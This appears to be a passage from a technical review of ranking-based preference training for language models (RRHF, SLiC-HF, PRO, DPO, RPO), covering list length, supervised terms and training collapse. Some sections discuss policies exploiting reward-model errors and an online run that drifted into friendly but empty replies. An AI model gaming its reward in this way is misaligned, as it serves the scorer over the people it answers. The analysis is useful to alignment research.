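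Extra candidates helped when they were often better than the responses already in the list. In the LLaMA rows, adding four of the model's own responses to the two from the dataset tripled the list length but raised the average reward of the best response in each list by only 0.01, and the trained policy did slightly worse. For Alpaca, the same extension raised that average by 0.33 and the trained policy's reward by 0.29.

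The choice of candidates could also make a policy worse. Training on only the dataset's two responses lowered Alpaca's average reward from −1.18 to −1.31. LLaMA and the fine-tuned version of Alpaca also ended at −1.31, although they started from very different rewards.

The pattern is empirical, and nothing in RRHF's loss makes training stop at the best-in-list average. Imitating the best responses does not fully explain it either, since fine-tuning on them without the ranking loss gave a reward of −1.14, below the best-in-list average of −1.00. The comparison is approximate because Yuan and colleagues cut the test responses off after the first turn of dialogue but scored the training responses in full. Their equation for the claim also doesn't match their measurements. It takes the highest of the sources' average rewards, which would describe the best single source, but they measured the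 average of each list's highest reward, which is higher.

### How far best-of-n changes the distribution

Best-of-n sampling can change the distribution of responses by only a limited amount. Haldar and colleagues give a formula for the distribution of the response at each rank in a list of independent samples. For the top rank, with the candidates drawn from the reference model, it becomes

π_best(y | x) = n · F(y)^(n−1) · π_ref(y | x)

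where F(y) is the probability that a new sample has a reward no higher than y's. Over the winning responses, log F averages −1/n, so

KL(π_best ‖ π_ref) = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This formula is exact if all the responses have different rewards, and an upper bound otherwise. It gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.20 for n = 8 and 3.17 for n = 64 (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm).

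The limit applies to the best-of-n distribution but not to a policy trained with a ranking loss on the same samples. Since F(y) is at most 1, best-of-4 can make a response at most four times as probable as under the reference model, a log-ratio of 1.39. In the running example, the policy raised A's log-probability from −64 under the reference model to −60, a log-ratio of 4, so A is already about 55 times as probable. The pairwise logistic loss and the Plackett–Luce likelihood would keep raising A's score relative to the others. A policy can therefore match the average reward of best-of-n and still be much further from the reference model.

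### Longer lists from the same policy

Zhao and colleagues increased the number of sampled summaries per post from 8 to 64 for their 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF policy. Its win rate against the reference summaries rose from 86.21% to 86.41%, a difference well within sampling error for about 6,000 validation posts. The summaries grew from 38.0 to 40.5 words on average. The ranking model was again the judge, so even this small gain might not be a real improvement. The win rate still had room to rise, since the larger policy reached 96.10% with only eight candidates.

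SLiC-HF's tournament may explain part of this. With eight candidates, four of the seven pairs come from the first round, which matches candidates at random. With 64 candidates, 32 of the 63 pairs do. The proportion of random pairs falls only from 57% to 51%, so a typical comparison in the loss is much the same.

Liu and colleagues also varied the list length on Reddit summaries, sampling all candidates from the fine-tuned policy. Most losses did better with more than two responses per prompt, but only LiPO-λ improved steadily as the lists grew. This may be because the lambda weights are close to zero for the extra near-ties in a longer list, while the pairwise logistic loss and the Plackett–Luce likelihood count them in full.

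### Longer lists from different models

More candidates helped more clearly in the f-RPO experiments, which used responses from several models. Haldar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on rankings of different lengths, using either the Plackett–Luce likelihood or the total-variation version of f-RPO. With longer rankings, the policy ordered responses more like the reward model did and put the best response first more often.

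This test measured ranking, not the quality of generated text. Every test list contained five responses, which favours policies trained on longer lists. The candidates were also unusually unequal in reward. Responses from the smallest generating model averaged 4.02 and came last in about 80% of lists, while those from the other four sources averaged between 16.7 and 18.7. Longer lists were therefore more likely to include an obviously weak answer, which samples from a single policy may not include.

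Song and colleagues tested PRO with two to five responses per prompt. They started with the two in the Helpful and Harmless data and added up to three more in four ways:

- one, two or three responses from Alpaca
- one, two or three responses from ChatGPT
- a response from Curie, an older OpenAI model, then one from Alpaca, then one from ChatGPT
- responses from these three models in an order unrelated to their quality

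Longer lists generally gave higher rewards, but the gain depended on which model wrote the added responses. The first response from Alpaca brought most of the gain available from that model, whereas each additional response from ChatGPT helped. At length four, adding one response each from Curie and Alpaca worked better than adding two from Alpaca, although Curie's responses had the lower average reward (48.71 against 52.72). At length five, adding one response from each of the three models did almost as well as adding three from ChatGPT.

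Song and colleagues infer that varied responses, including bad ones, help a model recognize what to avoid. A simpler possibility is that a second Alpaca response often resembles the first and so adds little. Either explanation would fit SLiC-HF's result that 56 more summaries from the same policy made almost no difference.

### The confound in PRO's length test

PRO gives its supervised term, meant to keep the text fluent, a weight of 0.05(K − 1)², which grows with the list length K.

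| List length K | Supervised weight | Stages in the ranking loss | Supervised weight per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.20 |

Between list lengths two and five, the weight on the supervised term grows by a factor of 16. The ranking loss gains stages too, but the supervised weight per stage still quadruples. The response the model is trained to imitate also gets better, because adding ChatGPT's answers often changes which response is best. A higher reward at length five could therefore come from the ranking, stronger imitation or better text to imitate.

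The results for three responses help to separate these causes. With the same list length and supervised weight, adding ChatGPT's response gave a reward more than 9 points higher than adding Alpaca's, so the source alone made a large difference. Fine-tuning on the best response, with no ranking loss, also gained about 9 points from Alpaca's response and 15 from ChatGPT's, so imitation alone could provide much of the improvement.

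The growing weight on the supervised term can't explain the whole improvement from two responses to three. When Song and colleagues removed that term, adding a third response still raised the reward from 53.25 to 59.71 with Alpaca's response and to 67.84 with ChatGPT's. They did not report this check for lists of four and five responses. A cleaner test would keep the weight fixed and draw every added response from one source.

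### Choosing a pair from hundreds of samples

More samples can also help without a longer list in the loss. A developer can draw many responses and train on just two of them, usually the best and the worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with increasing numbers of samples. They sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with the ArmoRM reward model, and trained with DPO. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

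| Samples per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.75% |
| 2 | 31.86% |
| 5 | 45.23% |
| 20 | 46.88% |
| 60 | 42.98% |
| 400 | 42.01% |

Increasing the number of samples from two to five improved all four tested models, by 0.9 to 13.4 points. Adding samples beyond five helped little or made results worse. The Llama base model's scores fluctuated without a clear gain, and the instruction-tuned Mistral model improved slightly before declining.

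To find out why, Xiao and colleagues chose pairs by their position in each prompt's reward distribution. They took the highest and lowest rewards, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations on either side of it. With 200 samples per prompt, they trained each of the four models on all 21 possible pairs. They then repeated 11 of the pairs with 400 samples on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Rejected response | Preferred: highest of 400 | Preferred: two deviations above the mean |
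|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| Two deviations below the mean | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| One deviation below the mean | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| At the mean | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| One deviation above the mean | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| Two deviations above the mean | 28.42% | |

In the first column, only the rejected response changes. Replacing the lowest-reward response of 400 with one two standard deviations below the mean raised the win rate by seven points, so the harm came from the extreme bottom of the list. When both responses had high rewards, as in the last rows, the policy learned much less, as one would expect from comparisons that the reward model ranks poorly.

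Responses chosen as the closest match to three or four standard deviations below the mean were almost as harmful as the lowest one, but this adds little evidence. If rewards are normally distributed, the lowest of 200 samples is on average about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so it is often the closest match to those targets.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Training on the responses with the highest and lowest rewards gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. They also argue that the reward gap grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), which makes DPO's loss flatten and leaves little to learn. That argument is weaker, because DPO's loss depends on the policy's log-ratios. A large reward gap doesn't make the loss small until the policy has learned to separate the two responses. Another possible explanation is that an extreme outlier contains a rare and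 obvious fault, such as broken formatting, and learning to avoid it would do little to improve ordinary answers.

To fix this, they take the best of all n samples as the preferred response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They use the worst of five to approximate a reward two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed rewards, it is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below, but the table suggests that the difference matters little. With this rule, performance generally rose as n went from 5 to 200, though Llama-3-8B-Instruct's dropped slightly after 100. With the best of 400 and a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean, the win rate was 49.09%, about four points higher than with five samples, which is a modest gain for 80 times as much sampling.

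### Did larger samples increase reward exploitation?

Choosing the best of more samples selects more strongly for both quality and errors in the reward model. Suppose again that rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and that part of this variation comes from independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Errors then make up a quarter of the variance and, on average, a quarter of the winner's lead over the mean. Going from four samples to 64 raises the average lead from 1.03 to 2.34. The part due to error rises from 0.26 to 0.59, and the real advantage rises from 0.77 to 1.76. Larger samples would do more harm if the reward model occasionally made very large errors, because they would be more likely to contain one.

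The experiments don't settle whether exploitation occurred. Xiao and colleagues report win rates from an independent judge for the policies trained on many samples, but not the average reward. If the reward had risen while the win rate fell, that would have been good evidence of exploitation. The decline in win rate also largely disappeared when they kept the highest-scoring response and changed only the rejected one, so errors at the top of the list are unlikely to be the main cause. SLiC-HF reports a ranking-model score for its policy with 64 candidates, but no human evaluation. That policy's longer summaries are compatible with mild exploitation but don't demonstrate it.

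### Using a small part of a large sample

In *AMPO*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) train on one preferred response and a small set of rejected ones instead of a single pair. They argue that training on dozens of candidates takes too much memory and that many of them are near-duplicates. Their loss resembles the first stage of the Plackett–Luce likelihood, with an adjustment for each response's reward. They always use the highest-reward response as the preferred one, and they propose three ways to choose the k rejected ones.

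The simplest takes the k lowest rewards. The second groups the responses by meaning and takes the worst from each group, so that one common kind of failure doesn't fill the whole set. The third chooses the set S that minimizes

Σ e^(r̄ − r_i) · (distance from response i to the nearest member of S)

where r̄ is the average reward and the distance measures difference in meaning. The idea is that lowering one response also lowers similar ones, so the chosen responses should lie close to as many bad answers as possible. Gupta and colleagues scale rewards to between 0 and 1, which means that the worst response can count at most e (about 2.7) times as much as the best. Coverage therefore has a large influence on the choice. They report better AlpacaEval results than SimPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

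Choosing responses by meaning helps because 64 samples from one policy may contain only a few distinct answers. It also avoids relying entirely on the lowest-reward responses, which worked poorly as rejected responses in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

Many developers still sample only a few responses per prompt. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) describes five as enough for significant gains and trains on the best and worst. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) samples four from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and has three evaluators score each response for helpfulness, factual accuracy and conciseness. For 13,559 training prompts, that already comes to 54,236 responses and 162,708 scores.

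## The added supervised term

A ranking loss only compares candidates with one another, so RRHF, SLiC-HF and PRO add a second loss that raises the probability of one good response, y*:

L = L_rank − w · log π(y* | x)

In RRHF, y* is the candidate with the highest reward and w is 1. SLiC-HF uses either the human-written reference or the best sampled summary, with a weight λ whose value Zhao and colleagues do not give. PRO uses the top-ranked response and a weight that grows with the list length. LiPO has no supervised term and relies on its reference model instead.

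### A sum or an average?

These weights can't be interpreted without knowing whether the log-probability is summed or averaged over tokens. For response A in the running example, the supervised loss is 60 as a sum and 1.5 as an average, while the RRHF ranking loss is 1.0. The gradients differ by the same factor. RRHF's ranking loss raises the log-probability of each of A's 40 tokens with a weight of 0.05. A summed supervised term adds 1 per token, which is twenty times that weight, and an averaged term adds 0.025, which is half of it.

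RRHF's published equation sums the supervised loss over tokens, but the training code may average it. Yuan and colleagues describe the code as about 30 lines added to an existing fine-tuning script, and fine-tuning software usually averages over tokens. Their results also fit an average better, because removing the ranking loss eliminated most of Alpaca's gain in reward. With a sum, the ranking loss would supply only a twentieth of the gradient on the best response, so removing it would probably have mattered less. However, the ranking loss also lowers the probabilities of the other candidates, which the supervised term doesn't do directly.

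### Imitation, level and distance from the start

The supervised term could help by teaching the policy to imitate the best response, by stopping the probabilities of all the candidates from falling together, or by keeping the policy close to its starting point. These effects are easy to confuse because they all tend to keep the text fluent.

Shifting all the responses' scores by the same amount leaves the ranking losses of RRHF and SLiC-HF unchanged, but it changes the supervised term. If the averages of A, B, C and D all fell by 1, the supervised loss on A would rise from 1.5 to 2.5, or from 60 to 100 if summed over tokens instead of averaged.

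A loss on score differences guarantees little about the individual scores, as Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) show in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*. For a broad family of smooth losses that includes DPO, they prove that adding a comparison with a very small weight never reduces the preferred response's lead, provided that training has reached a well-behaved minimum. They have no such general guarantee for the preferred response's own score. When they trained six Llama models on UltraFeedback, single gradient steps sometimes lowered the preferred response's score and sometimes raised the rejected one's.

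A small calculation shows how much supervision would prevent such a fall. The earlier example of one training step had squared gradient lengths of 4 for the better response and 9 for the worse one, and an inner product of 5. The better response's score changed by 4 − 5 = −1, in units of the step size. With a supervised term of weight w on the same score, the changes become

better response: 4(1 + w) − 5, worse response: 5(1 + w) − 9

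The better response's score stops falling once w reaches 0.25. A larger w raises that score but slows the separation of the two responses, because the lead grows by 3 − w. With w = 1, the better response's score rises by 3 and the worse one's by 1, so the lead grows by only 2.

The supervised term also continues to train the model after the ranking loss reaches zero. Once RRHF's margin loss is zero for every pair in a list, training on that list is ordinary fine-tuning on its best response.

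### Ablations in RRHF and SLiC-HF

In RRHF, imitation alone explains little of the improvement, since fine-tuning on the best candidate raised Alpaca's reward by only 0.04. Training with the ranking loss alone would show what the supervised term contributes. The nearest evidence is a preliminary test in which Yuan and colleagues multiplied the ranking loss by 10 and 100, as the BRIO work had suggested, and both weights gave worse results than a weight of 1.

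*Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) reports that even a weight of 1 can be too large. RRHF's loss pushes down a worse response at full strength whenever that response has the higher score, however good it is in other respects. In the paper's reasoning experiments, a weight of 1 substantially harmed performance, and the paper suggests that the best weight depends on the task. This seems plausible for mathematics, where a wrong solution may share most of its steps with a right one, so making the wrong solution less probable also makes correct steps less probable.

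SLiC-HF allows a test of imitation, because Zhao and colleagues tried two targets of different quality. Fine-tuning on the best of eight sampled summaries had already improved the policy, so these summaries were clearly worth imitating. As the target of the supervised term, however, they led to much the same win rates as the reference texts:

| Judge used to rank the samples | Target: reference text | Target: best sample |
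|---|---|---|
| Pointwise reward model | 82.42% | 83.52% |
| Pairwise ranking model | 86.21% | 85.51% |

The average length of the summaries also changed by less than half a word. If the supervised term had worked mainly through imitation, the better target should have helped. The result is consistent with the term stabilizing training, in which case any fluent and reasonably probable text would work as a target. It also means SLiC-HF can work without reference texts.

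These experiments don't show that SLiC-HF needs the term. LiPO's modified SLiC baseline omitted it and still beat the Reddit references in 67% of the independent judge's comparisons. But that baseline used log-ratios as scores, and the LiPO experiments kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate from each run, so they would have discarded a checkpoint whose text had degenerated.

### Removing the term from PRO

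PRO has the most complete ablation. Song and colleagues removed the supervised term, the temperature, and both together. Each cell gives the reward from the separate evaluation model, followed by BLEU.

| Training loss | Two original responses | With one from Alpaca | With one from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised term only | 48.83 / 21.80 | 57.66 / 23.70 | 63.83 / 22.45 |
| Full PRO | 55.35 / 21.54 | 58.72 / 22.11 | 67.97 / 23.07 |
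| Without the temperature | 55.04 / 21.41 | 58.40 / 21.34 | 68.40 / 22.98 |
| Without the supervised term | 53.25 / 9.85 | 59.71 / 18.29 | 67.84 / 21.84 |
| Without either | 46.17 / 5.14 | 32.33 / 2.05 | 43.16 / 6.25 |

Removing only the supervised term had little effect on the reward, which rose by a point with Alpaca's responses. BLEU fell in all three cases, by more than half on the two-response data. A low BLEU score doesn't prove that the text is bad, because a good answer can use different words from the reference. The supervised term also trains the policy on responses from the dataset, which should by itself raise the word overlap with the reference.

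The last row is harder to explain away, because training with Alpaca's responses but without either component made LLaMA worse on both measures. Before any training, it scored 38.94 for reward and 13.13 for BLEU.

The temperature's effect on the candidates' scores would explain much of this pattern. In lists of three or more responses, the temperature pushes the scores up as a group. This can partly replace the supervised term, and removing that term lowers BLEU by only 1.2 to 3.8 points. With two responses, the temperature has no such effect, so nothing fixes the overall level of the scores once the supervised term is gone, and BLEU falls by 11.7 points. Removing both the supervised term and the temperature also leaves the level free in the longer lists, and BLEU collapses there too.

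This account is consistent with the table, but it is unproven and incomplete. On the two-response data, keeping the temperature without the supervised term gave a reward 7 points higher than removing both. For a pair, the temperature mainly weakens the push to separate nearly equal responses. That is closer to Song and colleagues' explanation, in which the temperature prevents heavy penalties for nearly equal responses and the supervised term helps by giving the best response more weight. Measuring the candidates' log-probabilities during training would help distinguish the two explanations.

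On the two-response data, the supervised term more than doubled BLEU with a weight w of only 0.05. Such a small weight may be enough because a pairwise loss does not push the level in either direction, so even a weak push from the supervised term adds up over thousands of steps.

Reward on harmlessness prompts is a poor check by itself, because it can fall only slightly when the policy gets much worse. With ChatGPT's responses and neither component, the policy's reward on these prompts was 69.61, close to full PRO's 73.08, but BLEU fell from 15.53 to 5.93. On the three sets of helpfulness prompts, the reward fell from about 66 to about 33.

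### When the ranking is unreliable

A supervised term is limited by the quality of the response it imitates. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on questions it had answered correctly in all eight samples. Since every candidate was correct, three of the rankings relied on other signs of quality. One came from the model's own pairwise judgements, another came from a 30-billion-parameter model, and a third put the solutions with the least uncertain token predictions first. A fourth ranking was random.

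One variant of RRHF multiplies each pair's loss by σ(r_better − r_worse), so a near-tie counts about half as much as a clear win. In an experiment with this variant on the GSM8K mathematics problems, the ranking loss had a weight of 0.1. The starting model solved 67.83% of the test problems on a single attempt, and fine-tuning on correct solutions raised this to 68.10%.

| Source of the ranking | DPO | RRHF variant |
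|---|---|---|
| 30-billion-parameter model | 75.52% | 70.29% |
| Lowest uncertainty | 71.17% | 70.50% |
| Random | 67.74% | 64.57% |
| The model's own judgements | 69.34% | 55.43% |

The model's own rankings had a correlation of −0.2 with the larger model's, so they were slightly worse than random. DPO still worked with these rankings, but the RRHF variant lost 12 points, even though its supervised term always trained on a correct solution.

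Hiss and colleagues suggest that DPO's implicit KL constraint limited the damage, while the RRHF variant had only its supervised term as a constraint. It is unclear which of the variant's two losses caused the harm. Under the model's own rankings, the ranking loss raises the top solution's average log-probability with a weight of at most about 0.5. The supervised term in the published equation is a sum over tokens, so for a solution of 150 tokens its weight on the same average would be 150, and nearly all the harm must have come from imitating badly chosen solutions. If the code averages over tokens instead, that weight would be 1, and the ranking loss could have caused much of the harm.

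Their other task gave the opposite result. The model had to add and subtract six to ten numbers of six to ten digits each, and its initial accuracy was 10.63%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions raised this to 19.38%, DPO with the uncertainty ranking to 16.28%, and the RRHF variant with the same ranking to 29.25%. Imitating a reliable procedure helped on its own in this task, and DPO had no term that trained the model to do so. The supervised term may therefore matter more when the model has a procedure to learn than it does for summaries, where SLiC-HF's choice of target made no clear difference.

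### How it differs from a KL penalty

The supervised term is a different constraint from a KL penalty, but Zhao and colleagues say it similarly keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model, without needing a second copy of the weights. They add that a KL term performed about as well in the original SLiC experiments.

A KL penalty is zero when the policy equals the reference model and grows as they diverge, regardless of the text's quality. The supervised term instead raises the probability of y*, whatever its source. If y* is the best of n independent samples from the starting model, the supervised term alone is lowest when the policy matches the best-of-n distribution. For n = 8, that distribution's KL divergence from the starting model is at most 1.20 nats, so the minimum is close to the starting model. This bound does not apply if y* is an answer from ChatGPT.

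The two terms also penalize new kinds of text differently. Suppose training moves 10% of the policy's probability to an empty phrase that the starting model wrote once in a million times, and all other responses become 10% less probable. The supervised loss rises by −log 0.9, about 0.11. The KL divergence rises by about 1.06, ten times as much, because it is averaged over the policy's own output, which includes the new phrase. Each penalty also depends on its term's weight, but only the KL term depends on how improbable the phrase was before training.

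The supervised term can also reinforce bad replies, because it trains on the candidate with the highest reward. It was present throughout RRHF's online experiment, which still ended in friendly but empty replies. Once those replies scored best, the term trained the model to produce more of them. Yuan and colleagues also tried subtracting a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, from each candidate's reward. A reply that had become much more probable than under the starting model could then lose the top rank and stop being the target. With the penalty, the reward fell from 0.34 to −0.86 and perplexity from 63.78 to 19.76.

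An example with three possible responses shows a case in which the supervised term does better. It comes from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. The true rewards of a, b and c are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a beats b. DPO's loss is then

log(1 + (π(b) / π(a))^β)

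Any policy with π(b) = 0 and π(a) above zero minimizes this loss. One such policy gives a and c probabilities of 0.5 each, which makes c, the worst response, five times as probable as before, although it does not appear in the data. Liu and colleagues add the supervised loss −log π(a), and the policy that minimizes the combined loss always produces a.

Among the policies with π(b) = 0, a KL penalty would instead favor the one closest to the reference model. That policy assigns probability 0.82 to a and 0.18 to c. It keeps the reference model's odds between a and c, so c becomes more probable than it was. The supervised term removes c completely, which is right in this example. It would also remove c if c were the best response, because c does not appear in the data.

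### The supervised term as an adversarial regularizer

Liu and colleagues generalize this example into a theorem about DPO with a supervised term, a combination they call Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). They argue that overoptimization happens because a finite set of comparisons leaves the rewards of some responses uncertain. Many reward functions fit the data about equally well, and a policy may exploit one that overestimates the reward of responses the data barely cover.

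Their remedy is to choose the policy that does best against the least favourable plausible reward function:

max over π, min over r: η · E[r(x, y) − r(x, y_base) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L_data(r)

Here y comes from the policy, y_base comes from a fixed baseline policy, and L_data is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons. The minimization selects a reward function that fits the data well but gives the policy little advantage over the baseline. A high reward therefore helps the policy only if the comparisons support it. The baseline is necessary because comparisons determine only differences between rewards.

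This problem looks hard to solve for a language model, but it simplifies in three steps:

1. Under suitable conditions, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter, so one can first find the best policy for each reward function.
2. That policy is the known solution from DPO, the reference model reweighted by e^(r/β). Its KL-penalized reward is β · log Z(x), where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
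3. Rewriting the reward as r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x) turns L_data into DPO's loss. In the remaining expression, −r(x, y_base) + β · log Z(x), the two terms with Z cancel and leave −β · log π(y_base | x) plus a constant.

The result is

L_RPO = L_DPO + ηβ · E[−log π(y_base | x)]

The second part is an ordinary fine-tuning loss on responses from the baseline. In the experiments, these are the preferred responses in the dataset.

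The guarantee compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π whose responses the data cover well. If J is the average true reward, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [√6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)]] / (4√N)

N is the number of comparisons, and ι grows slowly with the complexity of the set of possible reward functions. C measures how much larger errors in reward differences could be on the responses of π and the baseline than on the training pairs. Quadrupling N roughly halves the bound.

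The proof needs several assumptions:

- The labels are random draws from the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward.
- The true reward is among the functions considered, all of which lie between 0 and R.
- C is finite for the policy π in the comparison. The data need not cover every possible policy.
- For the simplification to RPO, the set of reward functions must be compact and meet a condition similar to convexity.

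Linear reward functions can meet the last condition, but there is no proof that the rewards a neural network can represent also meet it. The theorem also concerns the exact solution of the optimization problem, which training only approximates. The bound can be very loose, because the factor (1 + e^R)² is about 445 when rewards span 3 points, as in the running example, and nearly 500 million when they span 10. The theorem is therefore better evidence for adding a supervised term than for how much the term helps.

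The derivation's assumption about labels is the main limit on applying it to ranking losses. In RRHF, SLiC-HF and PRO, the order usually comes from a learned reward model. If that model systematically scores long or flattering answers too high, its labels are not draws from the true reward, and more labels would not correct the error. The guarantee would then apply, at best, to the reward model's own scores. The derivation also depends on DPO's log-ratio, so it does not cover RRHF's margin loss or PRO's averaged scores.

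The theory does fit SLiC-HF's finding that reference texts and best samples worked about equally well as targets. It requires the data to cover the baseline well, but the baseline need not be especially good, since its purpose is to provide a point of comparison.

### RPO in practice

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts, and a Gemma model on a mixture of about 7,000 examples. They set η to 0.005 and kept the other settings the same as for DPO. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10.

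| Model | Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | DPO | 7.278 | 21.15% | 17.27% |
| Mistral | RPO | 7.381 | 23.28% | 21.01% |
| Gemma | DPO | 7.688 | 15.36% | 13.69% |
| Gemma | RPO | 7.916 | 15.51% | 13.85% |

RPO was ahead on every measure, but the Gemma model's gain on AlpacaEval was negligible. In direct comparisons on 150 held-out prompts per model, GPT-4 chose RPO's response over DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. Even when pooled, these results aren't clearly different from an even split.

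The experiments also provide indirect evidence about overoptimization. Liu and colleagues treat a fall in the log-probability of the preferred responses as a consequence of overoptimization, and show that this fall was much smaller with RPO. But the supervised term raises that log-probability, so the fall should shrink whether or not the policy exploited fewer errors. A stronger test would compare a learned reward with an independent measure of quality as training continued.

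The combination has become a standard option in training software. Swift's *Human Preference Alignment Training Documentation* describes a library that mixes a supervised loss into DPO to stabilize training, with a default weight of 1, and recommends fine-tuning on the preferred answers before DPO begins. The default is numerically at least 200 times RPO's ηβ for any β up to 1, but the effective difference may be smaller. If the library averages the loss over tokens, a weight of 1 on a 200-token answer equals a weight of 0.005 on the summed loss. Neither setting guarantees stability, and work from 2026 found that text can still collapse with a supervised term in place.

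## Stability: when the ranking improves and the text degenerates

When Zhao and colleagues trained SLiC-HF directly on human comparisons, the ranking loss fell as expected, but the policy's summaries kept getting longer. Training on the policy's own ranked samples converged reliably. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the summaries grew longer because the policy was trained on summaries written by other models.

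A falling ranking loss can accompany three different problems:

- Unstable optimization, in which the loss or some property of the output does not settle as training continues. The growing summaries are a mild case.
- Falling probabilities of good and bad responses together, while the difference between them grows.
- Collapse of the generated text, for example into endless repetition of one word.

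These problems often overlap, but a policy can have one without the others.

### Likelihood displacement

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a simple example of falling probabilities. The table shows average log-probabilities for GPT-2 Medium during DPO training on 100 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data.

| Epoch | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Difference |
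|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The difference grew by 117 nats, which lowered the loss, but the log-probability of the preferred responses also fell by 61 nats. Practical training runs make only a few passes over the data, so the effect here is extremely large by comparison.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. The lost probability goes to other responses. The displacement is harmless if these are equally good, such as paraphrases, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if they are much worse.

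To test where the probability goes, they used prompts that a model could answer in one token, by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. After some ordinary fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

| Model | Training preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
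|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went mainly to variants of the preferred token, such as the same word in lower case. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

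The cause is how a language model computes probabilities. At each position, the model produces a vector called the hidden state. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and its inner product with the hidden state is the token's logit, which determines the token's probability. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose each vector were a single number: 2 for Yes, −2 for No and −3 for Never. Training the model to prefer No to Never then moves the hidden state in the positive direction, because −2 − (−3) = +1. A move of 1 raises the logit of Yes by 2 and lowers the logits of No and Never by 2 and 3. The step also adjusts the tokens' own vectors in No's favour, but this may not offset the drop in No's logit.

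For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden states. If H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

A higher score predicts more displacement. When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs chosen at different levels of the score, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

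In the most worrying result, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, and the models refused less often afterwards. The refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The training pairs were sampled from the models themselves, which already refused often, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Adding a supervised term prevented the fall. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate further than the supervised term did.

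This is another reason to be careful with near-ties. In these experiments, a small ranking model chose between two refusals, and choosing at random gave similar results, so the harm didn't depend on getting the order wrong. A full ordering of four refusals would contain six such pairs. The theory applies to any loss that depends on the difference between two summed log-probabilities, including SLiC's margin loss with minor changes. But DPO often improves general instruction following, so Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless there.

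*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes this fall from squeezing, in which the lost probability concentrates on outputs that the model already rates as highly probable. In the most severe failures, the probability instead goes to a token that was extremely unlikely under the starting model.

### Collapse onto one token

*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) trained models mainly with PRO's ranking term, the Plackett–Luce likelihood over average log-probabilities. It multiplied the scores by a constant β (0.12 for most of the data) and usually left out PRO's temperature and supervised term. The main dataset has 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. The standard run trained a small set of added weights for three passes over the lists, or 504 steps.

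On 600 unseen lists, the resulting Llama-2-7B policy gave the best response the highest score 99.5% of the time and ordered more than 94% of pairs correctly. But 96% of its samples degenerated, nearly all by repeating "textt", a word fragment to which the base model had assigned very low probability. Li and colleagues also measured how probability shifted between tokens, relative to the base model, at each position in the rejected responses. The token "textt" gained 89% of the probability that other tokens lost.

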